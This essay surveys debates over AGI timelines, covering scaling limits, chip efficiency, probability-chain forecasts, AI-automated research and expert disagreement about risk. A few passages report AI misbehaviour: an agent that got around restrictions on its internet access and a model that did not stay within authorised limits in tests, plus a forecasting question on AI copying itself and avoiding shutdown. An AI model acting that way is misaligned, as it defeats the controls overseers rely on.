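Allen and Greaves were replying to Kurzweil, who expected machines to far surpass human intelligence by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast computers, and that researchers can get this software only by understanding the brain, duplicating one, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three would take too long.

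Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". They say, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons, so each discovery leaves more to explain. Duplicating a brain is no easier, because a map of its parts does not show how they work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird, whose flight nobody could simulate from an anatomical diagram alone. They expected the brake to slow AI research as well.

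Kurzweil answered a week later in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He calculated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and estimated that half concerns the brain. A brain that grows from so little information must consist largely of repeated patterns, so scientists do not have to understand every connection separately. But as with Zador's genomic bottleneck, compact rules could still take a long time to find, and they would not show what a brain will do once it has grown.

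Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake", the idea that progress slows as researchers uncover more of the complexity of intelligence, has described neuroscience better than AI since their 2011 article. Nobody has emulated even a worm, but AlexNet appeared within a year of the article, and developers have since built far more capable networks without understanding them well. AI Impacts fairly criticizes Allen and Greaves for never measuring the rate of progress in either field. Without such a measure, their argument can't distinguish between AGI arriving in 2040 and in 2140.

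*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, gives better evidence that research gets harder. It found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet chip density kept doubling, because companies kept hiring more researchers. Growing difficulty delays a technology only if the effort behind it doesn't grow fast enough to compensate.

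### What another year of scaling takes

Epoch estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. Better chips account for part of this growth. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second on 300 watts. The B200, announced in 2024, can perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ on about 1,000 watts, an improvement of roughly 1.5-fold a year per chip and 1.3-fold a year per watt.

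The rest has to come from more chips, more power and more money. The growth rates in the table assume that training runs do not get longer and that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra expected. The rates for data follow the common rule that the optimal amount of training text grows with the square root of the computation.

| Input | Figure for 2026 | Yearly growth needed | Nearest limit |
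|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $89 billion of data-centre sales by Nvidia in three months | 2.4-fold | Factories for advanced memory and packaging |
| Electricity | 946 megawatts at the largest AI data centre | 2.8-fold | Power plants and grid connections |
| Money | $725 billion of planned investment by four companies | 2.7-fold for the largest training run | Cash flow and willing lenders |
| Data | 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's largest model | 1.9-fold | About 300 trillion tokens of public text |

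Money may run short first. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest the $725 billion in 2026, according to a count in Tom's Hardware, which is 77% more than in 2025 but well short of 2.7-fold growth. The largest training run can outgrow total investment for a while by taking a bigger share of it, but that share would have to grow about 1.5-fold every year. Even 77% growth cannot last long, because it would bring the four companies' investment to about $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of American GDP.

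The electricity figure is for xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked first in September. If the power for one training run started at that level and grew 2.8-fold a year, it would match the average consumption of the United States in six years. Generating power on site and spreading a run over several locations only postpone the limit.

Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports that Nvidia's total revenue slightly more than doubled in a year, so the supply of chips is growing at roughly the pace required. But only a few companies can make the memory and packaging the chips need, and a new factory takes years to build.

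Epoch researchers estimate that people have written and made public 300 trillion tokens of text. That is about nine times what DeepSeek used, and it would last a little over three years. A sceptic in Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 dialogue *Will Scaling Work?* claims that the shortage is far worse, with developers having 100,000 times less data than they need. He doubts that models can make up the difference by generating their own training data. Models already generate such data in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, so a shortage of text mainly threatens progress in work that cannot be checked this way.

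Epoch considered these limits together in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, hundreds of times larger than those of 2026, would probably be feasible by 2030. The most likely constraints were power and chips. Investors may not pay for such a run, but if Epoch is right, physical shortages will not end scaling in the next few years, when many forecasters expect AGI.

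### Are chips about to stop improving?

Dettmers, who made one of the highest estimates of the brain's computing power, gave a different reason for doubt in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. Chips have to move data as well as calculate, and shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of calculation much faster than that of data movement. Most of a modern chip's area already goes to memory. Designers could easily add more arithmetic units, but these would sit idle waiting for data.

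Dettmers says graphics processors stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Chips have gone from 16-bit to 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, which leaves few bits to remove. He thinks improvements in how companies connect chips within a data centre will run out in 2026 or 2027.

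He believes that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. For years, chips improved exponentially too, which offset that growth and kept the cost of progress rising slowly. Without those improvements, the cost grows exponentially, and he predicted that scaling had one or perhaps two more years left.

His claim about 2018 looks too strong. The V100 and B200 figures are both for 16-bit arithmetic, so lower precision cannot explain why the newer chip does more than five times as many operations per watt. He is right that some of the easiest gains can be made only once, but he does not show that engineers have run out of them.

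A week later Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, published a reply called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Fu says that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' capacity, that running a finished model often uses less than 10%, and that better software could recover much of the unused capacity. He adds that the models of 2025 had been trained on old hardware, so they did not show what the newest clusters of more than 100,000 chips could do. Fu works for Together AI, which sells computing for AI and has an obvious interest in this conclusion.

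Using more of the chips' capacity would help, but only to a limited extent. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would give a fivefold gain, which is about 15 months of growth at 3.6-fold a year, and no program will reach 100%. Some of the waste comes from the problem Dettmers describes, since chips do no arithmetic while they wait for data. He still made moving data central to his case when he debated Fu on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026).

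Dettmers's argument about chips does not fully support his title, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, and he expects robots to have little economic effect because data from the physical world cost too much to collect. He does think AI is useful. In January 2026 he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and disclosed that an AI model had produced over 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, mostly from his dictation.

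Suppose that Dettmers is right about chips and that in 2030 AGI still needs a thousand times more effective compute than anyone has. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap at different growth rates, using estimates by Epoch and Cotra.

| What keeps growing after 2030 | Growth in effective compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at Epoch's recent rate | 10.7-fold a year | 3 years |
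| Chips and algorithms at Cotra's rates, spending only with GDP | 1.8-fold a year | 12 years |
| Algorithms alone, at Epoch's rate | 3.0-fold a year | 6 years |
| Algorithms alone, at Cotra's rate | 1.3-fold a year | 26 years |

A delay of decades is therefore quite possible, but it would take more than chips no longer improving. Spending would also have to level off, algorithms would have to improve slowly, and AGI would have to need far more computation than developers will have in 2030.

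### Multiplying ten probabilities

A forecaster can also list the steps required for AGI and multiply their probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) takes this approach. It was written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both authors thought AGI was likely eventually. The paper defines "transformative AGI" as machines that do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that companies have already deployed on a large scale. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

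| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
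| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

The product is

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

or 0.4%. The five technical steps alone come to about 1.1%, so even a world with no wars, regulation or other setbacks would have little chance.

The lowest figure, 16%, depends heavily on comparisons with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's main range, though they allow that AGI might need much less. They also judge computers to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expect hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, as Carlsmith thinks more likely than not, a fraction of one B200 could supply it, and hardware cost would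 hardly be an obstacle.

Raising only this step to 60% increases the total from 0.4% to 1.5%. If the algorithms also rise to 90% and fast learning to 80%, the total is 4.5%. Putting robots and production at 80% each brings it to about 10%, the bottom of the judges' range. Removing all five derailments as well gives 28%. Someone has to disagree with several of the estimates to reach a high total, but a person who is optimistic about AI would naturally raise several of them at once.

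Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all succeeding. The usual objection is that such lists ignore correlations between the steps. If five steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, the chance that all succeed is 3%. But if AI research is equally likely to be easy, giving each step a 90% chance, or hard, giving each a 10% chance, then each step still has a 50% chance overall, and the chance that all five succeed is about 30%.

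Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they used conditional probabilities, which take correlations into account. They did adjust some figures for this reason, assuming, for example, that a world on the way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war. The method is sound if the adjustments are large enough. In the imaginary example, the correct probabilities would be 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and 89% for the third, because each success makes it more likely that the research is easy. The actual list starts at 60%, 40% and 16%. Later steps may be harder, but the figures make little allowance for the help that an AGI that had already learned to outpace people could give in designing its own chips and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this help but doubted that it would speed things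 up much.

Lists of steps to AGI can also leave out alternative routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this by keeping the steps general, but a failed step might only delay AGI or change its form. A model that learns each job slowly could still replace many workers once a company copied it. A war could interrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan, or make governments spend far more on AI.

Much of the result comes from their demanding definition. Their first two steps, which concern algorithms, have a combined probability of 24%. This is their estimate of the chance that by 2043 someone will know how to build an AGI that learns faster than people, leaving aside cost, robots and mass production. They are sceptical, but they consider such an AGI a real possibility.

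### How much AI research does AI do?

The main reason to expect that these obstacles won't delay AGI for decades is that AI may do more and more of the research. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), they had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

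The same month, Anthropic reported that its Claude models, supervised by people, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact percentage is not very reliable, but the rating method probably doesn't account for all of such a large rise. Sarma and colleagues regard the automation of AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They suggest that planners rethink long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of that research.

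The share of research work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up the research. If AI did half the work instantly, projects would finish only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Checking AI's work also takes time. Dettmers spent over 100 hours building a system of agents to handle his email, but found when he timed himself that he was faster with ordinary Gmail, because he still had to read and correct the agents' drafts.

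METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold is more informative, but the acceleration may not be self-sustaining. For that, each improvement in AI would have to lead to enough extra research to produce the next improvement at least as quickly, even if the company stopped adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was not yet strong enough for that. Both findings can be true, because AI can make research much faster while companies are also adding people and computing power.

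### Returns to research

Whether the feedback becomes self-sustaining depends on how fast AI research gets harder, which is a more precise version of the complexity brake. Naam gives an example in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N², and that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. It can design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.4. That successor can design one only 19% more intelligent than itself, the next gain is 9%, and so on. Together, these gains amount to one more doubling.

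With an exponent of k instead of 2, an initial doubling leads to a further total gain of

2^(1/k + 1/k² + 1/k³ + …) = 2^(1/(k − 1))

This is a factor of 2 when k is 2 and about 1,000 when k is 1.1. When k is 1 or less, there is no limit. Small differences in how quickly research gets harder can therefore determine whether self-improvement fades out or transforms the field.

The model is too simple to show which will happen. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, quotes another version of Naam's example in which the AI can design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The arithmetic is similar, since 1.4 is 70% of 2, but in this version the AI starts from scratch instead of building on its own design. Under the same rule, the human team could never have built an AI twice as intelligent as itself. Naam's example also doesn't account for real researchers' ability to work longer on a hard problem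 and keep what earlier researchers learned.

Economists and AI researchers have tried to measure the returns to software research directly, by comparing growth in research effort with growth in software efficiency. Estimates vary by field. Some work on computer vision suggests that returns are high enough for self-sustaining growth, while work on the chess program Stockfish suggests they are slightly too low. None of these estimates comes from a field in which AI did most of the research.

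Even with high returns, automated researchers would need computers for their experiments. An AI system can think of a thousand ideas overnight, but if testing each one takes a week on 10,000 chips, most will have to wait. Dettmers argues that superintelligence would hardly speed up the development and manufacture of memory chips. He may underestimate what it could do, but factories take longer to build than programs. Automated research would therefore probably speed up algorithmic progress first, since that needs no new factories. Algorithmic progress also accounts for the difference between the 6-year and 26-year waits in the earlier example.

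### Delays by choice

Some of the delays in 2026 had causes other than chips or diminishing returns. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August. In September it paused further training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

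OpenAI paused because its systems were capable enough to cause trouble and it could not control them well enough. These pauses are not evidence that the companies had reached the limits of what they could build. But if companies or governments require reliable control before training continues, solving that problem becomes part of the engineering, and nobody knows how long it will take. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for such delays in 2023. Their figures for regulation and for delays caused by AI itself imply a 37% chance that at least one would prevent transformative AGI from arriving by 2043, even if everything else went well.

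## Do people who expect AGI later worry less about its long-term effects?

People who expect AGI later tend to see less danger in the coming decades, but not necessarily less in the long run. The most detailed evidence comes from a study of 22 forecasters, split into two equal groups. The typical forecaster in the first group expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, while the typical forecaster in the second didn't expect this until 2450. The first group thought AI was far more likely to destroy humanity by 2100, but the two groups gave similar chances of serious harm over the next thousand years. Larger surveys provide much less evidence about the link, because few compare each person's expected date with their level of concern.

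### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the institute recruited people with opposing views to find out why.

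The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all taken part in the tournament, where they put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and gave good reasons. The 11 "concerned" participants were researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested the first candidates.

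The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing online. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy producing less than $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

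The groups persuaded each other even less than this small movement suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' average estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose.

### When the two groups expected trouble

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, and the concerned group gave 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its chance of such AI puts the risk if the technology arrives at roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Disagreement about whether anyone will build it this century therefore explains almost none of the gap between their risk estimates.

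Disagreement about speed may explain much more. Two people can both expect powerful AI by 2100 even if one expects it in 2035 and the other in 2095. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The sceptics also expected a long delay between powerful AI and AI that runs the world, and three of the 11 thought AI would probably never displace humans. They argued that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the technology widely.

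Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The figures are medians of separate answers, so the periods do not add up exactly.)

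Most of the narrowing comes from the broader definition of harm. The concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times theirs for the broader set of outcomes by the same date. Extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.3. The sceptics thus doubted both that disaster would come soon and that it would be total. One sceptic, given the alias James, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

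Nobody has shown that people can forecast questions like these even a few decades ahead, let alone a thousand years. The near-agreement over the longer period is better evidence that the sceptics took the danger seriously than that its probability is 30% to 40%.

### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates. The best one for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

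Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whose estimates of catastrophe were 22.9% and 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If they did not, it would shrink to 19.2. Combining the pair's forecasts gives about a 22% chance of the first result, so the expected gap is

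0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The best question anyone found would therefore close the gap by about one point. (The study's own measure, which uses logarithms, puts the reduction at about 5%.)

News about AI's progress would affect people's worry even less. Learning whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030, or write popular apps and academic articles on its own, would not change the median person's level of worry in either group. Explosive growth by 2070 would be a much clearer sign of transformative AI, but it would not necessarily make people more worried about catastrophe. Of the 22 participants, ten said it would make them more worried, eight said less, and four said neither. Some of the eight reasoned that people must have kept control of any AI that produced so much growth.

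These answers depend on people knowing how they will react to future events. Concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but several revised their estimates during the project because of policy news.

Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the dispute. The groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that everyone would die only if many things went wrong. The concerned group thought that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, and that human survival would require many things to go right. Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. If leading AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to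 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

The study cannot show how often late timelines and low concern go together in general, because the organisers chose participants who disagreed about risk. Its forecasts are also from 2023. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI did so in 2025. Some participants in the study may have changed their minds since 2023.

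### Why larger surveys do not settle it

Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%. This suggests that expecting the technology earlier doesn't make people much more worried. The evidence is weak because the samples differed and many people answer such questions with round numbers. It also doesn't show whether the individuals who gave early dates were the ones who gave high risks.

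*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked about attitudes more directly. Field emailed about 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 responded, most of them academics. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Of those who answered, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". This belief correlated strongly with other views about AI risk.

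That statement combines a forecast with a judgement about whether to worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 and is very worried about it would have to disagree, just like someone who expects it next year. The correlation therefore doesn't show that expecting AGI later makes people less concerned. 77% also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Those who did may have been thinking of catastrophes that would not require AGI.

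Field also reports correlations with "timelines", but the term here refers to when respondents *want* AGI to be built, not when they expect it. People who wanted it sooner tended to be less worried.

AI safety researchers in the survey were the most confident that existing methods can produce AGI, and they were also by far the most worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that existing methods are enough was 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. But every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them. Most came from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

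Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and survival) were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who are already worried may be more likely to read about the subject. Giving respondents a short text on AI risk had no statistically clear effect. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had much more exposure to the arguments, and their views barely changed either.

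The link between expecting AGI later and worrying less is clearer for unemployment. Anthropic found this link when it compared its staff with the public, but the result can't be extended to human extinction.

### Four positions

Views about timing and danger can combine in several ways, and well-known people hold most of the combinations.

Paul Christiano's warning of November 2026 made clear that he thinks the danger is near. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as about 50%, but that figure comes from a campaign group's website and predates his warning.

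Sam Altman expects very capable AI soon and thinks people can manage it. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and proposed first getting AI to do what people want, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In December 2026 he still expected progress to speed up in 2027. He also thinks the technology could do harm, and his company paused some of its training in 2026 because of safety problems.

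Steven Byrnes, who criticised Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power, comes close to thinking that AGI is far away and still dangerous. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argued that language models will not lead to superhuman AI, but that a more brain-like kind of AI eventually will and could well be disastrous. However, he is thinking of years or decades, not centuries. Several of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics fit the position better. One of them, under the alias Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

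People who reject AGI have one less reason to worry about AI, but they can still worry about it for other reasons. Landgrebe and Smith think AGI is impossible and see no reason to fear it. In October 2026 they dismissed as hyperbole the idea that humanity is building the tools of its own destruction. They do worry about ordinary failures, such as outages caused by AI-written code that nobody has checked properly. Van Rooij and colleagues also consider AGI unattainable in practice, but they are alarmed by what belief in it is doing to psychology.

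Yann LeCun does not fit any of the four. He thinks that human-level AI is possible but needs methods other than today's language models, and that engineers can design it to be safe. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his estimate of the probability of catastrophe as 0%, while the 2023 post that Field cites puts it at less than 1%. His low estimate depends on his confidence in safe design as well as on his timeline.

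### Do hopes and interests shape timelines?

People on each side accuse the other of believing what suits them. Sceptics say that companies predict AGI soon to attract investors, and that safety researchers do so because they are frightened or want their work to seem urgent. People who expect AGI soon say that critics dismiss it because they dislike hype. Blake, another of the institute's sceptics, complained that people worried about AI spend too much time in like-minded "silos". One of Field's respondents was much ruder, comparing a forecast based on growing computing power to Kurzweil's predictions.

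These motives are plausible, but there is little direct evidence that they change anyone's forecast. For example, if the hope that AI will save them from death influenced people's forecasts, they would tend to predict that it will arrive just before the end of their own expected lifetimes. Armstrong and Sotala looked for this pattern in their collection of past predictions and did not find it.

The influence of commercial interest is harder to test. Anthropic's staff are far more optimistic about AI's abilities than the public, as one would expect if their jobs and shares influenced their judgement. But they also see unreleased models, and people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. Amodei's prediction about AI-written code erred in his company's favour, but forecasters with no such stake have often erred in the other direction.

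Some people with short timelines have acted against their financial interests. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His forecasts are hard to explain as attempts to promote OpenAI, though he now runs an organisation known for predicting AGI soon. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is a sensible precaution even without proof that any particular forecast is biased.

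Wishful thinking could also affect how people judge the danger. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", with an average of 3.4 out of 5. Those who thought nobody should ever build it averaged 1.8. Perhaps the first group believed this because they wanted AGI, but it is just as likely that the belief made them want it, which would be reasonable.

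The institute's study gives some evidence against the simplest accusations. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, so fear did not stop them from doing so. The sceptics thought powerful AI was about 90% likely this century, so they were not rejecting strong claims about AI out of distaste for hype. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility that motives other than seeking the truth kept the groups apart, but they did not test it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments made on the Lex Fridman podcast, finds that the two sides differ mainly in their predictions and their ideas about cause and effect, not in their moral values. However, the arguments people give in public may not be the reasons they hold their views.

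Researchers could learn more by following the same people for several years and recording when they expect AGI and how worried they are about it. If worry usually rose first and people then predicted earlier dates without new evidence about AI, fear would be a likely cause of the change. Until someone does this, a forecaster's motives are a reason to give less weight to a prediction made without supporting evidence, but a much weaker reason to dismiss one that comes with data and calculations others can check.

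## How much should doubt about near-term AGI change what is done now?

Governments, companies and researchers have to decide how much to prepare for AGI without knowing when it will arrive. Doubt about near-term AGI is a reason to prepare less. How much less depends on how long the preparations take, what they cost and how much harm they could prevent.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for waiting. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People may one day die of pollution there, he said, but nobody can do anything useful about it yet. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, and he was more worried about workers losing their jobs.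 According to Fortune (2016), he told a conference that he had no objection to committees on evil AI but did not want to sit on one.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, people wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody can know in advance how long a defence would take. He also rejected the comparison with Mars, because nobody was moving billions of people there, while companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

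Russell is right that a distant danger can need early work. But his asteroid comparison makes early work on AGI look easier than it is, because people would know the asteroid's path and what they had to deflect. Ng had also said that he did not know how to work productively on such a distant problem. This is a better reason to wait than distance alone, since people who don't know how AGI will work may prepare for the wrong kind of system.

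Some early work has proved useful, however. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method, developed partly for safety, for training AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. It became a standard way to make language models follow instructions. It also made chatbots much better products, so it may have sped up the development of the technology the researchers hoped to make less dangerous.

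### A rule for deciding when to prepare

A simple rule shows how a forecast should affect the decision. Prepare now if

p × L > C

C is the cost of preparing, L is the loss that preparing now would prevent, and p is the probability that, if people wait, AGI will arrive before they can finish preparing.

If preparing costs 1 and the preventable loss is 100, anyone who puts p above 1% should prepare. If the loss is only 10, the threshold rises to 10%. The table shows the expected benefit for three people with different forecasts.

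| Chance that AGI arrives too soon | Preventable loss of 10 | Preventable loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05, so wait | 0.5, so wait |
| 5% | 0.5, so wait | 5, so prepare |
| 60% | 6, so prepare | 60, so prepare |

People who give near-term AGI a 5% chance and people who give it a 60% chance should act differently only when the preventable loss is 10. Their disagreement matters most for measures that are expensive or would prevent only moderate harm.

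Russell's point about preparation time affects p. If people can expect five years' warning before AGI arrives, a two-year project can wait for the warning, but a ten-year project can't. The warning could be much shorter. Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 only in November 2026, so if he is right, anyone who waited for such evidence has about a year to prepare.

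Ng's doubt about whether early work is productive affects L, the damage that early work would prevent. A catastrophe might do 10,000 units of damage, but if early work would prevent only a thousandth of it, L is 10. If early work could not help at all, L would be zero and there would be no reason to prepare, even if AGI were coming next year.

### What each mistake would cost

People who favour early preparation often argue that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues give the case for and against this view. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may have to improvise. If it arrives in 2050, governments that started in the 2020s will have trained experts and learned to test AI earlier than necessary, but the experts and the knowledge will still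 be useful.

However, money spent on AGI is not available for present problems. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can block defensive uses of AI. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. Supporters can also use the argument to justify almost any amount of spending, since they can cite a small chance of catastrophe for each new measure.

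Sarma and colleagues recommend prioritizing measures that are worthwhile whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from a completely different technology. They want governments to say when a policy depends on AGI arriving by a certain date. For example, strict safety requirements that take effect soon make sense only if AGI is near, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it is further off. They also recommend different evidence for different kinds of policy.

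| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests show a dangerous ability, even before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Support for research and training | Continuously | Programmes take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
| Help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Governments can measure these effects and adjust their response |

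For security, governments would plan for the shortest plausible timeline. They can wait for evidence before helping workers, but they have to build the systems that deliver that help beforehand, because new unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic policy triggers. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, but no single result changed policy much. They admit that if AGI arrives within one to four years, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time.

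### Measures that make sense either way

Protection against biological and computer attacks is worthwhile on almost any forecast. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to transform society over decades, recommend several such measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, track access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Schools, hospitals and power grids could use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. Screening DNA orders can stop a terrorist equally well whether the design for a virus came from an AI system or a textbook.

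Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Some of their proposals depend on their view of AI. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the pair's earlier work, lists four groups of measures. One is based on the assumption that people will remain in control of AI, while another helps regardless of how AI develops.

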